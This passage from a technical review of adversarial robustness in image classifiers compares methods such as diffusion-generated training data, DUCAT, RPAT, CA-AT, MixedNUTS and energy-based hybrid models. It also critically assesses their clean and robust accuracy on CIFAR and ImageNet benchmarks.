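Image quality also mattered. Training with a million images that a diffusion model generated in only five steps gave 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy, well below the results with 20 steps.

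Beyond a million generated images, the network needed longer training to benefit much. With 20 million images and 2,400 passes, it reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy, using about six times as much computation for training. Gowal and colleagues had reached 87.50% and 63.38% with 100 million images from an older generative model and 2,000 passes. Generating the images takes additional computation, and Wang and colleagues generated five million to select the best million.

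They did not train an ordinary network on the generated images, but the accuracy gap must have narrowed. Without generated images, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches about 96%, 11.5 points above the robust network. Even if generated images raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 100%, it would be only 7.6 points above the best robust version. The real gap is probably closer to 4 points, because ordinary networks have less to gain.

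A small trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains. With a million generated images, lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. Both changes are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. Raising β above 5 lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), matching a classifier's internal features to a diffusion model's improves adversarial training more than generated images alone do.

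### Harder datasets and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, the best WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues reached 72.58% clean and 38.83% robust accuracy, compared with 62.41% and 32.06% for the best earlier WideResNet-28-10 trained without outside data. Its clean accuracy was still 8 points below the 80.75% of an ordinary version.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the benefit of generated images depended heavily on the diffusion model's training data. A robust network trained without generated images had 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a diffusion model trained on TinyImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. With a diffusion model trained on all of ImageNet, they rose to 65.19% and 31.30%. Much of that gain presumably comes from the additional real photographs used to train the diffusion model, and an ordinary network with access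 to them would probably improve too.

There is less evidence about extra data for full ImageNet. Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 models on the ImageNet leaderboard track use none. These models are on average about 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, even with over a million real training images. But ImageNet has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data could still be part of the cause.

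### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with size. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with β = 5. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

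N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other values from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their training sets. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best, with 267 million weights and the same training computation, had reached 70.69%. Clean accuracy was about 93% for both. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. This is the network that MeanSparse later modified.

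Clean accuracy grew much more slowly than robust accuracy. This last network is 6.4 points more robust than the best WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues but only 1.2 points more accurate on clean images. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which has far fewer weights than this last network and was trained only on the original images, is still more than 2 points more accurate on clean images than either. So scaling has raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of robust networks, but has not closed the gap in clean accuracy between them and ordinary networks.

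The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors, while the best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and two versions of the formula give somewhat different values for E, 0.48 and 0.52.

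### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the predicted ceiling comes from the images. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. If people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, human accuracy would average 90.46% on all 10,000, close to the predicted ceiling.

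The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as another animal in place of a horse. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

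This casts doubt on the claim that small perturbations don't affect people, which Prach and Lampert used to argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists. If a perturbed horse really looks like a deer, the two classes are within the perturbation budget of each other at that point, even though no two images from different classes in the dataset are that close. The usual budget of 8/255 would then be slightly too large for CIFAR-10, and some of the "errors" under attack would be reasonable answers.

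The study is small, however, and the reported figures imply that people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the attacks targeted the network, and perturbations designed to fool people might fool them more often.

Invalid images limit robust accuracy, but they don't directly explain why robust networks lose clean accuracy. They might contribute to that loss if they also appear during training, because the network would then learn, for example, to label a picture of a deer "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that training attacks create such images.

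### Fine-tuning pre-trained networks

Pre-training is another way to use more data. A network first learns from a large general dataset and is then fine-tuned on a smaller one. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness during fine-tuning. They started from a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images and fine-tuned it without adversarial examples, using seven methods on five datasets. They measured robustness against PGD attacks with a budget of only 1/255.

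Robust accuracy at first rose with clean accuracy, then fell while clean accuracy kept improving. On Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 object classes, robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after 400 updates and ended near 10%. The decline was gentlest on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the pre-training data, and steeper on tasks such as telling 200 bird species apart. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first adapts general features to the new task and later learns fragile ones.

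The trade-off depended on the fine-tuning method. Changing only the network's bias terms, the constants added within each layer, gave the best combinations of the two accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other three datasets, small trainable modules inserted near the attention layers did better. Updating every weight did worse than the best of these methods on all five datasets. Because the measurements come from successive stages of the same training runs, they are good evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But none of these networks was trained for robustness, so the measurements don't show how much accuracy a pre-trained network would lose if it were made robust.

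*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) measured this trade-off at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. It also proposed SAFT, which runs one pass of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, then continues from the pre-trained network and updates only those weights. The table gives results for a vision transformer with 85 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNet, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in brackets.

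| Dataset | Before adversarial fine-tuning | All weights updated | SAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.26% (0%) | 85.04% (41.16%) | 82.55% (41.61%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.10% (0%) | 64.14% (22.58%) | 62.60% (21.80%) |
| TinyImageNet | 80.94% (0%) | 58.82% (14.92%) | 54.40% (14.34%) |

Each row starts from the same pre-trained network, so the comparison with an ordinary model with the same resources is close to fair. Even when every weight can change, clean accuracy falls by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 22 on each of the other datasets, so pre-training on ordinary images doesn't close the gap by itself. These networks were trained without generated images and had only 40 passes of adversarial fine-tuning, so a longer run with more data might lose less accuracy.

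SAFT saves memory, but it usually lowers clean accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, it raises robust accuracy by less than half a point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Combined with TRADES, however, it is 0.8 points more accurate on clean images and 0.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack than updating every weight. The weights SAFT selects affect clean accuracy as well as robustness. When Wang and colleagues set the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero in a fully fine-tuned network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

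## Newer penalties and mixtures of two classifiers

More data narrows the gap in clean accuracy but doesn't close it. Several groups have tried to narrow it without extra data by changing the labels, loss, perturbations or gradients used in training. They disagree about why robust training lowers clean accuracy. Another approach combines two trained networks, one accurate and one robust.

Three of the four training methods below come from overlapping teams and use the same baseline, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 82.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 46.74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel's survey lists a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18, so the baseline loses about ten points.

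### Dummy classes for perturbed images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argued that requiring the same label for an image and its perturbed copy is too strict. They trained ResNet-18 with four robust methods and attacked each network with PGD-10. For more than 80% of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. All four failed on as much as 40% of the perturbed images, and images that fooled one network tended to fool the others.

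The researchers blamed the shared failures on the training goal, but the images involved could just be hard to classify. Each network mislabels 17% to 22% of the test images before any attack, and these errors presumably account for part of the 40%.

Their method, DUCAT, gives each class a "dummy" twin.

1. The last layer of the network grows from ten outputs to twenty, such as "cat" and "dummy cat".
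2. For a clean photograph of a cat, the target is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat".
3. For the perturbed copy, the target is 100% "dummy cat".
4. At test time, the system answers "cat" if either of the two outputs has the highest score.

The loss for a clean image x and its perturbed copy x′ is

−½ · [ 0.75 log p(cat|x) + 0.25 log p(dummy cat|x) ] − ½ · log p(dummy cat|x′)

On CIFAR-10, this loss replaces ordinary adversarial training only for the last 25 of 130 passes through the data. The 25% share on clean images links the twins. Without it, the network did very well against PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack.

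With the share in place, DUCAT reached 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% under AutoAttack, gains of 5.9 and 11.9 points over the baseline. But Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and its weights but not the final step, which converts "dummy cat" back to "cat". They reasoned that this step is outside the network's computation and that the dummy classes could be in any order. This assumes a weaker attacker than the white-box one that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

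The missing knowledge matters because standard attacks are designed only to stop "cat" from having the highest score. Suppose an attack leaves "cat" with a score of 2, "dummy cat" with 5 and "dog" with 3. The attack has met its goal, but the system still outputs "cat". To change the output, the attack must give some other class a higher score than both "cat" and "dummy cat".

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an attack with this aim in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. Its loss combines a term for "cat" and a term for "dummy cat", and at each step it gives more weight to whichever class has the higher score. The table shows the strongest version, which takes 1,000 steps and also targets specific wrong classes. MART is related to TRADES but puts more of its penalty on images the network tends to get wrong. Consistency training makes two altered copies of an image, perturbs each, and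 encourages the network to give similar outputs for both.

| Training method | Clean, alone | AutoAttack, alone | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, with DUCAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 47.72% | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

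In every row, DUCAT's robust accuracy under DAWA is below that of the same training method without DUCAT. The difference is 17 points for adversarial training. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, where DUCAT reaches 10.55% under DAWA and plain adversarial training reaches 25.02% under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to get around the dummy classes. They aimed PGD-10 at randomly chosen classes and found this less effective than ordinary PGD-10. But a random target is often a poor one, since it is much harder to make a classifier mistake a cat for a ship than for a dog.

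DUCAT therefore loses robustness to gain clean accuracy, and apparently loses more than necessary. In the original TRADES sweep, a ResNet-18 trained with β = 0.2 had 89.56% clean accuracy and 37.71% robust accuracy, both higher than DUCAT's. That robust accuracy was measured with PGD-20, though, so a stronger attack might reduce the difference.

### A penalty for uneven changes in the output

Wang and Liu (2025), two members of the DUCAT team, later reached almost the opposite diagnosis. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, they argued that adversarial training learns the hard perturbed images too well. They measured how much an attack changes a network's logits, the raw scores for each label. Random noise changed an ordinary network's logits more on images where it caused an error, but PGD-20 changed an adversarially trained network's logits less on images where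 the attack succeeded.

Wang and Liu concluded that the network already treats these images and their perturbed copies as very similar, so the problem must be that the decision boundary lies too close to them. In that case, forcing the outputs closer together would teach the network to ignore perturbations that could help move the boundary. The measurement fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. An image near the boundary needs only a small change in its logits to get a new label, so successful attacks could involve smaller changes even if the network had not learned those images especially well.

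Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty to the usual loss on perturbed images. It takes the point halfway between a clean image x and its perturbed copy x′, called m here, and compares how fast the logits z change on each side:

‖ (z(m) − z(x)) / 0.5 − (z(x′) − z(m)) / 0.5 ‖²

The training loss uses the average of the squared differences. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 8 for the clean image, 7 at the midpoint and 2 for the perturbed copy. The two rates are −2 and −10, which gives a squared difference of 64. If the midpoint value were 5, the rates would be equal and the penalty would be zero. The penalty allows the output to change as long as it changes steadily. Yang and colleagues tested a similar method, locally linear regularisation, which applies to the loss.

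With RPAT, the ResNet-18 reached 83.20% clean accuracy and 48.00% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but clean accuracy rose by only 0.3, about as much as the baseline varies between runs. Adding the penalty to consistency training raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.3. Adding it to MART lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.3.

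The largest gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a WideResNet-34-10 trained with Wang and Liu's penalty added to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the network's weights during training. Clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. An ordinary network of this design reaches 95.29% clean accuracy, so most of the gap remains.

### Weaker perturbations near the boundary

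*Robust Alignment* focuses on "boundary images", which the network labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel with a perturbation of at most 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. In an experiment with ResNet-18, reducing the training perturbations on these images to a tenth of their usual size, or to zero, had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable weak perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images made the network much less robust.

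The proposed explanation is that full-strength perturbations of images near the decision boundary contain no pattern the network can learn from and only complicate the boundary, which lowers accuracy on new images.

The resulting method, RAAT, changes adversarial training by using the weak perturbation for boundary images and adding a consistency term for images that the network labels correctly. To compute that term, RAAT makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping and flipping it, and attacks each one. It then blends the attacked copies and compares the network's output for the blend with the same blend of its outputs for the two clean copies. If the clean copies get 90% and 70% for "cat", an equal blend of the attacked copies should get 80%. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the two compared outputs.

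RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, 0.8 and 1.2 points above the baseline. Both gains are larger than the reported variation of 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs. But consistency training, which inspired RAAT's extra term, reaches 83.42% and 47.72%, and RAAT's lead over it is within that variation. On a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76% and left clean accuracy at about 87.5%. An ordinary network reaches 96.00% clean accuracy.

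### Weighting by the conflict between gradients

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, attributed the trade-off to the way training combines its two goals. At each step, the losses on clean and perturbed images each give a gradient for the network's weights, and many methods add the two gradients in fixed proportions. If the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel and the network barely learns.

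Xue and colleagues measured this conflict as the product of the two gradients' lengths, multiplied by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They proved that under an ℓ∞ attack the conflict grows no faster than the square of the perturbation budget. They also tested the idea on a simple linear classifier for handwritten ones and twos, where a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. The conflict grew roughly with the square of the budget, while both accuracies fell. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, so this doesn't show that the conflict caused the fall.

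Their method, CA-AT, adds no penalty but adjusts the weight of the clean gradient at every step. With g_c for the clean gradient, g_a for the adversarial one and φ for the cosine of the angle between them, the update uses

- g_a + k · g_c if φ is at most γ
- g_c alone if φ is greater than γ

The user chooses γ, typically 0.8, and the program sets k so that the cosine between the combined gradient and the clean one is exactly γ. With γ = 0.8 and two gradients of equal length, k is 1.33 if they are at right angles and 1.65 if the cosine between them is −0.5.

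The rule has an odd jump at γ = 0.8. When φ is just below this value, k is almost zero and the network learns almost entirely from perturbed images, but when φ is just above it, the network learns only from clean ones.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues report 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% when training gives both losses equal weight. Accuracy rose from 47.03% to 74.42% under PGD and from 39.96% to 63.01% under AutoPGD, the version of PGD with automatic step sizes. Their main CIFAR-10 results don't include the full AutoAttack.

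These robust accuracies are hard to believe. The leaderboard's ResNet-18 trained on ten million synthetic images reaches only 55.54% under AutoAttack. Increasing the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered CA-AT's accuracy under PGD by just four points, although the attacker could then change every colour value by an eighth of its range. At 32/255, a baseline ResNet-34 kept 54.43% accuracy under PGD but only 8.80% under single-step FGSM. When a single-step attack beats an iterative one, it is a warning sign of gradient masking, so the PGD attack was probably failing.

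One possible cause is an unusual batch normalisation setting. A network normally stores averages during training and uses them to rescale its features at test time. Xue and colleagues turned off these stored averages, so the network's prediction for an image can depend on the other images in the batch. This might disrupt an attack, although the baseline networks had the same setting.

They did compare the methods sensibly, by varying the weight in ordinary adversarial training and γ in CA-AT and plotting a curve for each. Most of the CA-AT points had higher clean and robust accuracy, with smaller gains on CIFAR-100. If the attacks were unreliable, though, the curves don't show whether CA-AT improves the trade-off.

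### Conflicting diagnoses

The DUCAT team thought some perturbed images were too hard for a network to learn under their original labels, while Wang and Liu thought the network had learned them too well. Both sets of measurements could be right, because one is a count of wrong labels and the other is of changes in the logits. But the two diagnoses lead to different remedies. One is to give perturbed images a separate class, and the other is to keep the original class but let the output vary more.

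Researchers also disagree about images near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* describes two camps. One gives these images more weight because they are the most vulnerable, as in a 2021 method called GAIRAT. The other reduces their perturbations or weights, as MMA (2020) and HAT (2022) do. Wang and colleagues collected published results for all three on ResNet-18:

| Method | Treatment of boundary images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
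| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 83.22% | 33.35% |
| MMA | Weaker perturbations | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| HAT | Weaker perturbations | 84.90% | 49.08% |

GAIRAT and MMA are far less robust than the plain baseline, at 46.74%, while HAT is better than the baseline on both measures. Two methods from the same camp had very different results, so how much a method emphasizes boundary images can't fully explain the results. The training set-ups also differed.

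A small gain from a new penalty doesn't confirm the theory behind it. Dropout also improved some robust networks, though it isn't based on any theory about images near the decision boundary, and a new penalty could help in the same general way.

RPAT and RAAT seem to improve both clean and robust accuracy slightly when added to plain adversarial training, but neither does notably better than older methods that need no extra data. One of these, KD+SWA (2021), averages weights during training and learns from the softened outputs of other networks. In the collected results, it has 84.65% clean accuracy and 52.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, gains of 1.7 and 5.4 points over the same baseline. Its clean accuracy is still more than eight points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18.

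### Mixing the probabilities of two classifiers

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combined an accurate network with a robust one without further training. If g(x) is the accurate network's list of label probabilities and h(x) is the robust network's, the mixture is

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

The system picks the label with the highest mixed probability. It matches the accurate classifier when α = 0 and the robust one when α = 1.

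With α = 0.6, the robust network has a weight of 0.6 in the mixture and the accurate network has 0.4. On a clean photograph of a cat, the robust network might give "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, while the accurate one gives "cat" 99%. The mixture then gives "cat" 67%, which corrects the robust network's mistake. If an attacker perturbs another cat photograph so that the accurate network gives "dog" almost 100%, but the robust network still gives "cat" 90%, the mixture gives "cat" 54% and "dog" 46%, so the attack fails.

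The method therefore works only if the robust network has high confidence in its correct predictions, even under attack, and low confidence in its wrong ones. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks tend to behave this way.

Mixing logits instead of probabilities would remove the protection. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much a fooled network can change the result. Logits have no upper limit, so an attacker who controls the fragile network can raise its logit for "dog" above its logit for "cat" by as much as the network allows. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities, so a near-zero probability from either network can rule out a label. If the fooled network gives "cat" a probability of one in a billion, the logit mixture in the example makes "dog" about a thousand times as likely as "cat".

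This limit leads to a simple guarantee. The mixture is right whenever the robust network's probability for the correct label exceeds its probability for every other label by more than

(1 − α) / α

A lead of that size contributes more than 1 − α to the mixture, and the accurate network can subtract at most 1 − α. The required lead is 0.67 at α = 0.6 and 0.25 at α = 0.8. Below α = 0.5 it would be more than 1, which is impossible, so there is no guarantee.

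Bai and colleagues report that mixing can halve the robust classifier's clean error while keeping about 80% of its robust accuracy. If the same held for the older network from Mądry's group, mixing would still trade robustness for accuracy, raising clean accuracy from 87.1% to 93.6% and lowering robust accuracy from 44.0% to about 35%.

### Adaptive mixtures and MixedNUTS

A fixed α mixes the two classifiers in the same proportion for every image. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), Bai, Anderson and colleagues added a third network that chooses α for each image. They adapted this network from a detector of adversarial examples, so it can give the robust classifier more weight when an image looks attacked.

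*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two classifiers without a third network. It transforms the robust network's logits with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, then turns them into probabilities. Mixing works because the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the transformation widens that difference.

On CIFAR-100, both systems contain a robust network with the same accuracy.

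| System | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive mixture | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The adaptive mixture gains more clean accuracy but also loses more robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the robust network already has 93.27% clean accuracy, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy, a much less favourable trade-off.

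The two mixtures also come closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞. The smallest gap in Bunzel's survey is 4.27 points, and MixedNUTS and the adaptive mixture differ from each other by 0.04 points.

### Attacking the whole mixture

DUCAT lost its advantage once an attack targeted the whole system, and a mixture could fail in the same way. An attacker who knows both networks can search for a perturbation that fools the fragile one and also makes the robust one less confident. With an adaptive mixture, the attacker can also try to fool the third network into favoring the wrong classifier.

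Even if the attacker controls the fragile network completely, the guarantee ensures that the mixture still correctly classifies every image on which the robust network has a large enough lead. The same applies to an adaptive mixture if α can't fall below some minimum above one half. But the guarantee depends on the robust network's lead under the worst perturbation, which an attack can only estimate. Proving that the guarantee applies to an image requires a certified lead.

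Bai and colleagues tested their systems with attacks on the complete mixture, including attacks designed for it, and most of the gain remained. These tests are much better evidence than an attack on one component would be. Gradient masking is still possible if the networks' predictions are very confident. Independent attacks like the one on DUCAT would make the results more convincing.

Changing α moves a mixture along a curve between its two components. The simplest mixture, which picks one of the two networks at random for each image, is therefore a useful baseline. In the CIFAR-100 systems, the accurate network reaches about 91% on clean images and has essentially no robustness. To match the clean accuracy of MixedNUTS, the random mixture would have to use the accurate network about half the time, and its robust accuracy would fall to about 21%, compared with almost 42% for MixedNUTS.

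Mixing thus loses much less robustness for the same gain in accuracy, but it doesn't increase both. It also requires running two large networks for every image. The accurate network was pre-trained on far more photographs, so some of the gain in clean accuracy comes from data that the robust network wasn't trained on.

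## Hybrid models trained on adversarial examples

A mixture gets its accuracy from one network and its robustness from another. Several groups have instead trained a single hybrid model on adversarial examples, hoping to make it accurate, robust and able to generate images. IGEBM and JEM were not trained on adversarial examples, so their results can't show whether a hybrid model trained that way still has to give up accuracy.

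### Cross-entropy as a difference of two energies

JEM gets two energies from a classifier's logits: E(x, y) for an image together with a label, and E(x) for the image alone. The softmax probability of label y is exp(−E(x, y)) divided by exp(−E(x)). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attacker can therefore raise the loss by raising E(x, y), which makes the image fit its correct label less well, or by lowering E(x), which happens when the image fits some other label better.

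Suppose a network has only two labels and assigns a photograph of a cat the logits 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Then E(x, cat) is −3, E(x) is −3.13 and the loss is 0.13. If an attack changes the logits to 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", E(x, cat) rises to −2, E(x) falls to −5.05 and the loss rises to 3.05.

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed image x′. The gradient for the network's weights is

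∇E(x′, y) − Σ p(k|x′) ∇E(x′, k), with the sum over all labels k

Each update lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energy of every label in proportion to its current probability. In the example, "dog" has a probability of 95% after the attack, so the update mainly lowers the "cat" energy and raises the "dog" energy.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues found that attacks raised E(x, y) and updates lowered it again, while the effect of the updates on E(x) fluctuated around zero. This makes sense because adding the same number to every logit shifts both energies equally and leaves the loss unchanged. They also found that attacking E(x, y) alone did as much damage as attacking the full loss. Either attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 from 94.39% to about 0.1%.

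*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia et al., 2024) examined how different attacks change E(x). On an ordinary network, PGD lowered E(x) sharply, so the network assigned the perturbed images a higher probability than real photographs. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label raised it, and Square Attack hardly changed it. So although adversarial images have high energy under their correct label, their E(x) is not necessarily high.

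They also followed the difference between E(x) and E(x′) during adversarial training. It stayed small at first and then grew quickly, just as robust error on test images began to rise. With TRADES it stayed almost constant. In terms of energies, the TRADES penalty is

Σ p(k|x) · [E(x′, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x′)

so the clean image's energies act as a fixed reference for those of the perturbed copy.

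### JEAT lowers the energy of attacked images

JEAT, the 2021 method of Zhu and colleagues, trains as follows.

1. It moves each image to a random point within the budget, then takes a single full-size step that raises E(x, y). The result is x′.
2. It draws a sample x̃ by Langevin sampling, as JEM does.
3. It updates the weights to make both the label and the perturbed image more probable.

The last step uses the classification loss and an energy term:

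[E(x′, y) − E(x′)] + [E(x′) − E(x̃)] = E(x′, y) − E(x̃)

JEM's objective has the same form but uses the clean image x instead of x′. JEAT raises the energy of samples in the same way as JEM but lowers the energy of attacked images instead of clean ones.

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. A lower FID is better. JEAT scored 38.24, almost the same as JEM's 38.40, while an adversarially trained classifier without an energy term scored 60.90.

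JEAT's clean accuracy is 85.16%, 7.7 points below JEM's. In later tests under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 28.43%, compared with 4.28% for JEM, so JEAT gives up some clean accuracy for robustness. But the older network from Mądry's group is better on both measures, with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. JEAT's use of a single-step attack in training may partly explain its weaker results, because Mądry's group found that training on such attacks could leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

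Hybrid models can also use adversarial examples only in the classification part of training. Korst and Asadulaev (2022) did this with JEM++ in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* and reported more stable training and better robustness.

### WEAT, a weighted version of TRADES

WEAT, the method of Mirza and colleagues, uses energy without training the network to model images. It multiplies the TRADES loss for each image by

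w = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

An image with energy −1 gets a weight of 0.76, and one with energy −10 gets 0.10. Mirza and colleagues chose this weighting because low-energy images seemed to increase overfitting, while high-energy images contributed more to robustness. The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients, so the network can't reduce its loss just by moving energies away from zero.

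One version of WEAT applies cross-entropy to the clean image, as TRADES does, and the other applies it to the perturbed copy. The table gives results for ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 82.43% (45.37%) | 54.78% (20.99%) |
| TRADES | 82.91% (49.46%) | 56.31% (24.29%) |
| WEAT, cross-entropy on clean images | 83.36% (49.02%) | 59.07% (24.88%) |
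| WEAT, cross-entropy on perturbed images | 81.00% (49.75%) | 56.57% (25.63%) |

Compared with TRADES on CIFAR-10, one version gains 0.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.4 points of robustness, while the other loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.3 points of robustness. On CIFAR-100, the version with cross-entropy on clean images improves on TRADES by 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robustness. The weighting seems to help on CIFAR-100 but hardly matters on CIFAR-10.

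Later papers list WEAT with an FID of 30.74, but that score belongs to a different network. Mirza and colleagues got it by generating images from a robust classifier that Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained on diffusion-generated images with an ℓ2 budget. With an ℓ∞ version of that classifier, the FID was 97.38. The combination of 83.36% clean accuracy, 49.02% robust accuracy and an FID of 30.74 therefore doesn't come from a single model.

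### Adversarial training in place of Langevin sampling

JEAT still depends on Langevin sampling, which makes hybrid training unstable. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced this sampling with DAT, a method that makes fake images and trains the network to tell them from real ones.

1. It takes an unrelated photograph from 80 Million Tiny Images and picks a class at random, say "dog".
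2. It changes the photograph in up to 40 or 50 small steps, each lowering E(x, dog). It adds no noise and sets no limit on the total change.

The loss for a real image x and a fake x̃, with σ for the logistic function, is

−log σ(−E(x)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x̃)))

The network learns to give real images low energy and fake images high energy. The size of each update depends on the energy. For a fake, it is proportional to σ(−E(x̃)), which is 0.99 at an energy of −5 but 0.007 at an energy of 5. Updates therefore become very small once a fake's energy is high enough, whereas JEM's updates stay at full strength and can make the energies grow without limit.

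The drawback of this stability is that the model can separate real images from fakes but can't distinguish common images from rare ones, because the ideal solution gives every possible real image an energy of exactly zero.

DAT adds this loss to ordinary adversarial training of the classifier. It starts from a network that is already robust, so the loss in performance from adding image generation is easy to see. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the robust accuracies below are not comparable with those for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

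| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.93% | 9.41 |
| Adversarial training | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| DAT, up to 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| DAT, up to 50 steps | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |

With up to 40 steps, DAT greatly improved image quality and kept the starting network's robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. That drop seems to come from how the program crops and alters the training images. When both parts of the training loss used the same strong alterations, clean accuracy was 92.68%, compared with 92.34% for adversarial training alone. Robust accuracy was also slightly higher, and FID was 15.35. Milder alterations for the energy part gave better images but lower accuracy.

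A version that started its fake images from random noise instead of the unrelated photographs had 92.05% clean accuracy and 75.03% robust accuracy, with an FID of 11.98, so the photographs don't explain the result either.

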